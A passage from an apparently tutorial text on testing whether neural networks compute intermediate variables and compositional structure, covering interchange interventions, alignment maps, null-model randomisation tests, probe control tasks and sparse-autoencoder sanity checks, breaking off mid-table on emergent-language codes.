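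The geometry of the model's token vectors better predicted how much the intermediate variable appeared. Every token has an input vector, which the model starts from, and an output vector, which it uses to score that token as an answer. For each task, Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for one fixed vector that, added to the input vector of x, would give the output vector of g(f(x)). They fitted it to 100 examples and measured the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual output vectors on the rest. The higher the similarity, the less the intermediate variable appeared (r² = 0.65). They hypothesize that the model computes the mapping in a single step if training has reduced it to adding a fixed vector, and computes f(x) first if not.

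The similarity score needs a control, because the answers to a task may resemble one another. If the output vectors for years all point in similar directions, one fixed vector can move every film title close to all of them without distinguishing a director born in 1942 from one born in 1971. Shuffling the answers within a task would show how much of the fit comes from this resemblance. The correlation held across five models, with an average r² of 0.66, but r² fell to 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick used a different decoding method on Llama 3 3B.

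### Swapping one author for another

To find out whether a network uses an intermediate result, researchers can replace it and predict what the network will do. This is an interchange intervention:

1. Write down the algorithm the network might be following, such as title → author → birth year.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input.
3. Copy the activations that supposedly hold the author from the source run into the base run.
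4. Let the base run continue, and compare its output with what the algorithm would give if someone replaced its author in the same way.

Suppose the base question asks for the birth year of the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, and the source question asks the same about *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. If the copied activations hold George Orwell, the base run should now give 1903. But it would also give 1903 if the copied activations already held the source run's final answer. A better source question asks for the country where the author of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was born, because the possible explanations then lead to different outputs:

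| What the copied activations hold | Output of the base run |
|---|---|
| the author, George Orwell | 1903 |
| the source run's final answer | India |
| nothing that later layers use | 1971 |

The copied activations could represent the book's title instead of its author, and later layers could map titles directly to years. Researchers can rule this out by copying the activations from a prompt that identifies Orwell without mentioning the book.

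The usual score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = pairs where the network's output matches the algorithm's / all pairs tested.

The baseline depends on how often the intervention should change the network's answer. If the intermediate variable has two equally common values, half of all pairs have the same value in both runs. An intervention that does nothing then scores 50%, provided the network normally answers correctly.

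Khandelwal and Pavlick ran a test of this kind on pairs of tasks that share a first step. For example, they copied activations from a run that translated a word's opposite into German into a run that translated another word's opposite into Spanish. The table gives the average changes in the model's preference for each possible answer, with "bogus" as the base word and "philosophical" as the source word to illustrate them:

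| Possible answer | Example | Change |
|---|---|---|
| the base run's original answer | auténtico | −0.95 |
| its German equivalent | authentisch | −0.40 |
| the source word's opposite, in Spanish | práctico | +0.20 |
| the source run's own answer | praktisch | +0.24 |

Only the rise of "práctico" requires the copied activations to hold the intermediate variable, "practical". This rise is evidence that the network uses the variable, but it is much smaller than the loss of the original answer, so the intervention disrupted the original computation more than it redirected it. The rise of "praktisch" shows that the activations also carried some information about German.

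The effects were smaller in the tasks that go from a product to its company's headquarters or chief executive. In the arithmetic tasks, the intervention mainly transferred the source run's final answer. The book and film tasks had no partner task with the same first step, so this test couldn't show whether the model maps films directly to years.

Other experiments have redirected answers more cleanly. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes Anthropic's study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Replacing the features for Texas with those for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a model that accepts images was given the Canadian flag and asked which administrative division contains the country's capital. Changing the activations related to Canada turned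 "Ottawa, Ontario" into "Athens, Attica". The researchers excluded tokens from the final answer when choosing what to change, so they weren't simply inserting the new answer. Across 40 such questions, changing the capital as well as the country gave them better control.

### Learning where the variable is

An interchange intervention requires researchers to know which activations to copy. A network may spread the author over hundreds of units that also represent other things. Atticus Geiger and colleagues therefore developed distributed alignment search, which learns a new set of coordinates for the activations. It uses an invertible function φ, called the alignment map:

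1. Apply φ to the activations of the base run and the source run.
2. Copy a few chosen coordinates from source to base.
3. Apply the inverse of φ to get ordinary activations, and let the base run continue.
4. Adjust φ by gradient descent until the outputs match the algorithm's.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy on new pairs.

In the original method, φ is a rotation. Each new coordinate is then a direction in activation space, so the method assumes that the network represents the variable linearly.

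The search trains φ to produce the outputs that the researchers hope to see, so it may create the variable it reports. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this becomes a complete loophole if φ can be any invertible function. It can then match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, under these conditions:

- there are at most countably many inputs, as there are with text;
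- different inputs produce different activations in every layer;
- every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output;
- the network is large enough, and has enough layers, to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, φ can recover the exact input from the activations and encode the algorithm's variables in separate coordinates. When an intervention creates a new combination of coordinates, the inverse of φ can map it to activations that produce the required answer. An unrestricted composition function can fit any code for much the same reason.

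Such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, using an algorithm whose intermediate variable is the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on Pythia language models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

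They also trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of items agree, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, the variable for whether a pair matches was much harder to find in the third layer than in the first. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The choice of map alone could therefore lead a researcher to opposite conclusions about where the network represents the variable.

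### Restricting the map

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but draws a different conclusion. It argues that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense if some map makes all the interventions work, because the map gives researchers complete control over the network in terms of the algorithm. But to be a good explanation, the algorithm should also predict what happens with new inputs.

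The paper gives the example of a child who judges whether two shapes match, whether two facial expressions match, and whether those two answers agree. If the child has learned the general algorithm and can tell up from down, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. Similarly, if researchers use faces to find a variable for "these two match", that variable should also work for arrows. If it doesn't, the variable represents at best a match between faces.

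Sutter and colleagues' own maps failed a test like this. In the sentence task, accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from those used to train φ. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from some examples will work on others. The equivalent test for the book task is to train φ on some authors and test it on the rest.

Another restriction is to allow only linear maps. On the sentence task, their accuracy rose roughly in step with the 410-million-parameter model's performance, as a measure of the model's structure should. But Sutter and colleagues couldn't formally justify preferring linear maps, and a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so the map may have learned part of the task. They recommend linear maps when there is independent reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. Otherwise, researchers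 have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. In the 410-million-parameter model, simpler maps became sufficient as training went on, which the eight-layer map's score would not have shown.

It also helps to specify where in the network the variable should be. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and an algorithm under every corresponding intervention may not show where any of the algorithm's variables are in the network. A stricter definition divides the network's variables into separate blocks and assigns each of the algorithm's variables to one block.

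### Linear maps can be fooled too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear maps can find variables the network doesn't use. Its main example is addition, where the intermediate variable is whether there is a carry. In 27 + 64, adding 7 and 4 produces a carry, and the answer is 91. Copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81.

A simplified network with two activations, a and b, shows how this can go wrong. The first, a, is 1 when there is a carry and −1 when there isn't, but later layers ignore it. The second, b, is normally 0, and later layers add 10 × b to an answer that the network has computed elsewhere. Now let φ replace a and b with their sum and difference:

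| | a | b | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 (carry) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 + 11 (no carry) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 27 + 64 with the sum from 18 + 11 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Copying the sum sets b to −1, so the network answers 81. Copying the other way sets b to 1 and adds ten, while copying between two inputs with the same carry changes nothing. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%, even though the network never uses a. The map connects a direction that detects the carry to an unrelated direction that changes the answer.

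Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in Llama 3.1 8B. Rotations alone couldn't align the carry variable, but adding a linear map on just two coordinates made the interventions work. Removing those two dimensions then lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can compensate for missing parts, so this doesn't prove that the dimensions were unused. But the researchers could also use the carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which ordinary carrying never does.

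They also suggest checking the angle between the direction that separates the inputs and the direction that changes the output. In both of their main spurious cases, the two were perpendicular. For a variable the model should use, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, the two directions could line up. Perpendicular directions are a warning sign, but not every spurious case will have them, since two unrelated directions can also lie at other angles.

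### From memorised answers to two stages

Researchers can track when a network starts using an intermediate variable by training it from scratch on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) created 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and many two-step combinations, and held out other combinations for testing.

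By about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned the training data almost perfectly but had never got more than 9.2% of new combinations right. Training for about 50 times as long raised that figure to nearly 100%. This late generalisation is called grokking.

In the final network, layers up to the fifth found the intermediate entity, and the layers above used it to find the answer. Before grokking began, the logit lens could already detect the entity in layer 5, but replacing that layer's activations rarely changed the answer. The effect of replacing them grew strongly during grokking. Wang and colleagues think the network was mostly recalling memorised combinations until it began to rely on the entity.

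They explain the change by comparing how much each solution has to store. The training data has nine two-step combinations for every single fact, so memorising everything means storing ten items per fact. The two-stage solution stores each fact at most twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper ones. Training also penalises large weights, which in the long run favours the solution that stores less.

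Wang and colleagues counted any change in the answer as an effect, so their test can't distinguish replacing the intermediate entity from damaging it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on a similar network in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They replaced the entity's activations with activations for the same entity taken from a different fact, which should leave the answer unchanged. Early in training this usually changed the answer, but later it usually didn't, and this shift coincided with the network's success on new combinations. Adding random noise instead did harm the answers, so the network wasn't just ignoring the activations.

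Yet the network still didn't have one reusable component for recalling facts. Zhang and colleagues included some facts in training only on their own, never as part of a combination, and tested what the network could do with them:

| First fact seen in combinations | Second fact seen in combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | solved |
| no | yes | solved later in training |
| yes | no | close to chance |
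| no | no | close to chance |

The upper layers learn to use a fact as a second step only if it appeared as a second step in training. The network learns its facts twice, just as Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice. Finding the intermediate variable therefore shows that the network works in stages, but not that both stages use the same mechanism.

Sharing weights between the network's lower and upper halves forces reuse, because activations then pass through the same layers twice. With this change, Zhang and colleagues' network solved all four kinds of combination.

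The link between grokking and the two-stage circuit is disputed. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that transformers follow the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data before and after grokking, and that grokking and the circuit can each occur without the other. Those experiments used networks that share weights between layers, unlike Wang and colleagues' main networks, and this may partly explain the different results. The training data also matter. In a simplified setting, *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that two-step reasoning from A to B to C requires training examples that map B to itself.

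### Two steps in larger models

Most of these small networks learned to predict only the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested whether this difference matters, using questions whose intermediate entity never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard transformer and two looped ones answered almost none of them. They then built looped networks that pass the intermediate entity to the second loop in the same form as an input word. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when they learned to predict only the answer. When they learned to predict every token, accuracy rose and then fell, because the second step failed even though the network could still recall both facts.

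Scale alone hasn't reliably solved the problem in ordinary pretraining either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. The models read three people's birth years and three statements, each giving another person the same birth year as one of the three. When asked for the birth year of one of these other people, no model reliably beat the one-in-three accuracy of guessing.

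Larger commercial models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that, without writing out any reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions about real facts. One example asks which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few documents are likely to connect Tesla with radon. An interchange intervention could test whether a model uses the number 86 to reach the answer. If it does, replacing its activations for 86 with activations for 79, taken from a question unrelated to chemistry, should change the answer to gold.

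## Checking the measurement against random and known networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many spots that some would match by chance, and it didn't correct for that.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. In its first example, researchers gave 300 film reviews to an untrained copy of the language model BERT, with random weights, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, and a probe predicted whether reviews were positive better than chance.

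Measures of compositional structure can go wrong. To interpret a score, researchers need to know what scores the method produces for networks without the structure, and whether it detects the structure in networks that have it.

### A randomisation test

The paper's remedy is to run the same method on B null models and compare the scores:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed one) / (B + 1).

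With B = 99, the denominator is 100. If none of the null networks scores as high as the real one, p is 1/100 = 0.01. If three do, p is 0.04, and if seven do, p is 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The formula works because a network that is no different from the nulls is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. The 1 in the numerator counts the observed network itself. Without it, p could be zero. The test is valid for any B, but a small B limits how low p can go, to 0.05 with 19 null networks.

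The paper applied this test to three probing tasks. Every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, but none was distinguishable from 100 copies with random weights. Only the middle layers beat the random copies at predicting parts of speech, such as noun and verb.

The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the language model Pythia-160m. The null networks kept the trained word vectors but had random weights everywhere else. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training those layers had helped. Comparing them with guessing instead would have overstated their contribution by including what the word vectors already explained.

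### Repeating the whole search

The test is fair only if the null networks go through every step that the trained network went through, including any tuning. Suppose researchers try 24 settings on the trained network and report the best score, but try only one setting on each of 99 null networks. If the trained network is no different from the nulls and the scores are independent, the chance that the best of its 24 scores is higher than all 99 null scores is 24/123, or about 20%, although the formula reports p = 0.01. The chance of getting p ≤ 0.05 is about 67%.

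The comparison between trained and untrained networks by Lepori and colleagues was open to this bias. Choosing a layer, a penalty, a role scheme or the best of several random starts can introduce the same bias. If researchers report the best of 12 layers, they should also take the best of 12 layers from each null network. This also corrects for multiple comparisons. Testing 12 independent layers separately at the 5% threshold would give at least one false positive 46% of the time.

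### What each null excludes

A low p-value shows only that the network differs from the null models used, so the choice of null models determines what the result means.

| Null model | What stays the same | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinitialised weights | inputs and architecture | structure inherited from the input | a lookup solution |
| Shuffled weights | also the sizes of the trained weights in each layer | a score that depends only on those sizes | a lookup solution |
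| Random attribute labels | the trained network and its activations | a fit so flexible that any labels would do | structure inherited from the input |
| Answers assigned at random to each combination | inputs, architecture and the need to learn an answer for every combination | a score that memorisation alone would produce | whether later layers use the structure |

To randomize the attribute labels, researchers have to move whole colour-and-shape labels between combinations, so that the pictures labelled "blue" no longer have a colour in common. All pictures of the same combination should still share a label, as with the bird species earlier. Swapping the names "red" and "blue" throughout the grid would not work, because the additive model would just swap the two vectors and fit equally well.

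A null model must also destroy the structure that the score measures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of the activations among the nulls that take little compute. Rotations are useful for testing claims about single units, but they do not change the additive R², so every null would have the same score as the real network and p would be 1.

### Networks that have to memorise

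A trained network could beat an untrained one and still be using a lookup solution. The untrained network lacks reusable parts, but it also hasn't learned which differences between pictures matter, and that alone could explain the gap.

A trained network can score higher than an untrained one even though it represents colour and shape less additively. Suppose that 90% of the variance in an untrained layer reflects the object's position in the picture and 10% reflects its colour and shape. If half of that 10% is additive, an additive model of colour and shape explains 5% of the total variance. Suppose the network then learns to ignore position, but does so with a lookup solution in which only 20% of the remaining variance is additive. Its score rises from 5% to 20%, while the additive share of the colour and shape variance falls from 50% to 20%.

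A better comparison is a network that has learned its task but can't have learned a rule. To build one for the grid, researchers give each combination the two-word answer of another combination chosen at random. The answer for a blue circle might be "green star", and for a blue square "red cross". Each answer still occurs equally often, and position still doesn't matter, but the network has to memorise the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that earlier work had shown neural networks can fit random labels, so this is feasible.

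The four-picture grid is too small for this null, because 8 of the 24 ways to assign the four answers are compositional. Those 8 only rename the colours and shapes or swap the two attributes. With three colours and three shapes, only 72 of the 362,880 assignments (0.02%) are compositional.

Researchers should score these networks by the colour and shape in the picture, not by the words in the answer. Near the output, even a memorising network may represent "blue" the same way for every answer that contains it, because it has to produce that word. Researchers should also train the memorising networks to the same accuracy as the real network, which may take longer.

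A score above all the memorising networks is good evidence of structure that memorisation doesn't produce, though the real network may still memorise some combinations. The main drawback is that each null network must be trained, which is practical for small networks but not when it means repeating the pretraining of a large language model 99 times.

### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang developed a way to measure memorisation that takes less compute, because it changes only what the probe has to learn and not the network. They studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 and used that tag wherever the word appeared. No linguistic rule predicts these tags, so the probe has to learn them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on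 the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

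The probe with 1,000 hidden units was barely more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it was much better at memorising random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, a common way to stop networks from memorising, didn't reliably help.

The control also changes the comparison with the untrained network, which used ELMo's word vectors but had random weights above them. A linear probe predicted the real tags almost as accurately from this network as from ELMo's second layer. But it learned random tags much less well from the second layer than from the untrained network, which suggests that it relied less on recognising individual words there. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe's accuracy on the real tags from that layer must come from properties that emerged in training.

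On a large grid, the equivalent control task gives each combination a random label. A linear probe on the lookup code can learn any such labels for the combinations it trains on, because every combination has its own unit. The shared-part code has only 50 units for 625 combinations, so a linear probe on it can't learn most labellings. A high control score could therefore come from a flexible probe or from a lookup code, and either one undermines the claim that the probe has found shared parts.

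*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random labels always reflects the probe alone. It argues that a capable pretrained model can learn arbitrary labels too, so the control score no longer isolates the probe's contribution. Its probe, which prompts a pretrained language model, scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to describe the labels given the activations, and reports that this works without tuning the probe for selectivity.

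More recent papers design control tasks to rule out a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting a particular hidden state will recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers outscore this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. On this scale, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On the grid, shuffling the shape labels within each colour would similarly show how much a shape probe relies on colour.

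*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes to track whether a running count is odd or even (its parity). When the researchers shuffled the labels between whole sequences, accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, compared with at least 99.97% for the real probes. This rules out memorisation by the probe, but the network still might not use the information the probe reads.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

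Sparse autoencoders don't train on labels, but researchers still need to know whether the features they find come from the language model's training. For the comparison mentioned earlier, Heap and colleagues made three sets of null models from the Pythia language models. The first replaced the weights in each matrix with random noise of the same mean and variance. The second kept the trained word vectors and randomised the rest, and the third used the models as they were before training.

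To score each feature, Heap and colleagues had a language model describe the text that activated it. A model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a set of passages were the ones that activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, features from the trained and random networks got overlapping scores. The scores fell almost to chance only when they gave the trained network a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that it couldn't recognise repeated words.

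This suggests that many of the random networks' features just detect particular words. Heap and colleagues found further evidence by measuring how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers. In random networks the range didn't widen, and features mostly responded to one or a few words. The usual score doesn't capture this difference, though the gap in that score between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest models.

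*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a follow-up comparing a trained Pythia-1B with a random one. The trained model did better on most of the tests, although the automated descriptions scored only slightly higher. Probes on the raw activations scored 94% on the trained model and 84% on the random one. On the random model, the autoencoder's features did only as well as the raw activations or worse. The paper cautions that its tests were meant to compare autoencoders on one model, not to compare different models.

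Two of the tests also gave opposite results. The trained model scored better on whether removing features can correct a biased probe, while the random model scored better on whether removing features damages only the intended probe. Neither result is strong evidence, because Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found serious faults in both tests. With 500 features removed, both scores fell as autoencoders trained, as if training made them worse. The probing results are more trustworthy, since a version of the probing test was the most reliable test in the audit.

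Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder rather than the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, froze part of the autoencoder at its random starting values and trained the rest. In a looser version, the feature directions could move as long as their cosine similarity with the starting directions stayed at 0.8 or more. This version almost matched normal autoencoders, scoring 0.88 on automated descriptions compared with their 0.90.

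But the loose version isn't very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the starting one, so it can still learn a lot. Reconstructions from completely frozen directions explained 58% of the variance in activations, compared with 79% for the loose version and 85% for normal training. Frozen directions were also worse at editing a single fact, such as a city's country. But they matched normal training on a test of whether one feature can identify a concept, with 70% accuracy for both at one setting. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

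### Networks with known programs

A method that never finds structure would pass every test on random networks. Researchers therefore also need positive controls, which are networks or data where they know the right answer.

One source of networks with known circuits is Tracr, which compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer. Researchers know which parts of the network carry out each step, so they can check a method's answer directly. Mondorf and colleagues tested their mask search on four small transformers with known circuits, and it recovered every neuron in those circuits. This shows the search can work, but compiled networks are unusually clean, with very sparse weights, so success on them may not carry over to ordinary networks.

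*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) made the test more realistic by training transformers to follow a known program. Training applies the interchange interventions described earlier and adjusts the weights until the output changes as it would in the program. It also penalises influence from outside the intended circuit, since the rest of the network could contain a second solution. The resulting networks keep Tracr's circuits but have more natural weights. The collection also includes a larger circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John. Gupta and colleagues use the collection to compare methods of finding circuits.

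Artificial activations provide another positive control, and they show that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors of 100 numbers by adding about 20 features at a time from a list of 3,200. Some features were far more common than others, as in real text. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, this type recovered 99.9%, while one of the others recovered 3 of the 3,200.

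It makes sense to test a compositionality measure on pairs of known networks that give the same answers, one using a shared part and the other using lookup. A useful method has to score the first network higher.

### Several explanations for one network

Even a method that passes all these tests may find several answers in the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check almost every possibility. Its main example, a network with two hidden layers of three units each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

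XOR has several natural breakdowns. One is "a or b, but not both", and another is "a without b, or b without a". These have different intermediate steps, so at most one would seem to describe how a particular network works. Méloux and colleagues tried both common ways of finding out:

- **Circuit first.** They removed units and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. Each could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 explanations in total.
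- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched the intermediate steps. They found 159 mappings with a perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and both algorithms had at least one.

These searches didn't use the unrestricted alignment maps that can match any algorithm to a network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced both numbers, but only up to four gates.

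The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. The networks are also tiny, so Méloux and colleagues trained a larger one to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

One cause is redundancy, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates with a small system that copies an input X to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since these two are the same size, but intervening on the units does. If X is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the full system outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so the correct explanation has to include both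 units.

In a large network, researchers may not know which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. But a perfect score for one breakdown isn't enough to show that a network contains particular reusable parts. Researchers should also score rival breakdowns and report all those that fit equally well. They can't use a randomisation test to choose between them, because several may score higher than the null networks.

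### A test plan for colours and shapes

Suppose a network names the colour and shape of an object, using 25 colours and 25 shapes, and researchers want to know whether it has a reusable representation of each. They train it on pictures of all 625 combinations, with objects in varied positions. Their score is the additive R² on combinations left out of the fit:

1. Choose addition as the composition function before looking at the activations.
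2. Set aside 125 combinations, five for each colour and five for each shape.
3. Fit the colour and shape vectors to the other 500 combinations in each of four hidden layers.
4. Predict the activations for the 125 combinations and record the R² of the best layer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on two hand-built networks, one with a shared-part code and one with a lookup code.
6. Repeat them on 99 models of each null type, choosing the best layer afresh each time.

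The hand-built networks show whether the method works at all. The shared-part code should score 1 and the lookup code slightly below 0, for the reason given in the earlier held-out calculation. The other controls each target one trivial explanation:

| Trivial explanation | Control | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too flexible | 125 combinations left out of the fit, and labels shuffled between combinations | the real labels predict the new combinations much better than shuffled ones |
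| The network uses a lookup table | networks trained on randomly assigned answers | the real network scores higher than almost all of them |
| The structure was already in the pictures | networks with reinitialised weights | the real network scores higher than almost all of them |
| The search created the result | the same fitting and choice of layer on every null | the real network still stands out |

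Suppose the network scores 0.62. None of the 99 sets of shuffled labels or 99 reinitialised networks reaches that score, so p is 0.01 for both comparisons. But seven of the memorising networks score 0.62 or more, which gives p = 0.08. The researchers can say that the score isn't just due to a flexible fit and that the structure isn't just inherited from the pictures, but not that the network has reusable parts, because networks that had to memorise their answers scored at least as high too often.

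Researchers who require p < 0.05 against each of the three nulls don't need to correct for running three tests. A network that fits one of the trivial explanations would pass only if it got p < 0.05 against the null that represents that explanation, which happens at most 5% of the time. Researchers should still train several copies of the real network, in case the first was unusual.

The last step is to check whether later layers use the structure. The researchers can take the activations for a blue square, subtract the vector for blue and add the vector for red. If the network then outputs "red square", its later layers respond to the colour vector as expected. This test can't replace the comparison with memorising networks, because the four-picture lookup code also passes it. The edit turns 0001 into (½, ½, −½, ½), and an output layer that adds up the units for each word then gives "red"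 and "square" a score of 1 and the other two words a score of 0.

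## Whether measured structure predicts success on new combinations

One reason to measure compositional structure is to predict how a network will handle combinations it wasn't trained on. A score is useful for this only if networks with higher scores get more new combinations right. It would also help to know whether success on new combinations implies structure, because if it does, a behavioural test would be enough to show that a network has structure. Studies since 2019 have reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they used different scores and held out different combinations.

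### Codes that networks invent

The early evidence comes from pairs of networks that invent a code to communicate. Andreas trained 100 such pairs. In each pair, a speaker received two objects with two attributes each and sent a short string of letters. The listener received only the string and had to describe both objects, with partial credit for partly correct answers. In each run, a third of the possible object pairs never appeared in training.

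Codes with a lower tree reconstruction error (TRE) had a smaller drop in reward between familiar and new object pairs (r = 0.50). But they also earned less reward overall (r = 0.57 between TRE and reward), largely because many of them were useless. If a speaker always sends the same message, its code has a TRE of zero, and its listener does equally badly on familiar and new objects, so reward doesn't drop. Useless codes don't fully explain the correlation between TRE and the drop in reward, because it was still 0.6 among speaker-listener pairs that earned more than 0.5 out of a possible 1 on new objects.

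A low TRE wasn't necessary for good results either. Two codes had TREs of 4.30 and 2.96, but their listeners earned almost the same reward on new objects (0.61 and 0.59).

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, ran a larger study with two to four attributes and up to 100 values for each. They trained on 90% of the combinations and analysed only pairs of networks with over 99.9% training accuracy, which excludes useless codes. They scored the codes by topographic similarity, positional disentanglement and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, which counts how often each letter appears regardless of position.

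At least one score correlated significantly with accuracy on new combinations in only 4 of 141 settings. With three tests per setting at the 1% level, chance alone would produce about four such settings. But the study usually had at most ten runs per setting, and a rank correlation from ten runs has to reach about 0.8 to be significant at that level. The study would therefore have missed most moderate correlations.

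Networks can generalise to new combinations with codes that score close to zero on positional disentanglement. In a setting with two attributes of 100 values each, codes with over 98% accuracy on new combinations had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72 and topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64.

High scores sometimes predicted success on new combinations. Across all settings, 90% of the codes with a positional disentanglement above 0.5 had more than 80% accuracy on new combinations. The figure was 50% for bag-of-symbols disentanglement and 11% for topographic similarity. However, these percentages mix large and small grids, and accuracy on new combinations rose with grid size (rank correlation 0.86). A score that tends to be high on small grids will look like a poor predictor for that reason alone.

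### How a listener can use an entangled code

In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) wrote the codes by hand, so only the listener had to learn. Their objects had two attributes with 31 values each. One code used a separate letter for each attribute. The other was the rotated code described earlier, in which the first letter stands for colour minus shape and the second for colour plus shape. Here the differences and sums wrap around at 31, as hours do at 12.

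Suppose the colour is 5 and the shape is 9. The first letter is 5 − 9 = −4, which wraps around to 27, and the second is 5 + 9 = 14. The two letters add up to 41, which wraps around to 10, or twice the colour. Subtracting the first from the second gives −13, which wraps around to 18, or twice the shape. The listener then halves each result to recover the colour and shape, adding 31 first if the result is odd. This rule works for every combination, including new ones.

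The listeners didn't learn the rule, although they trained on 80% of the combinations. They did very well with the rotated code when the task was to output the sum and difference instead:

| Task | Accuracy on new combinations, separate letters | Accuracy on new combinations, rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Name the two attributes | 97% | 8–10% |
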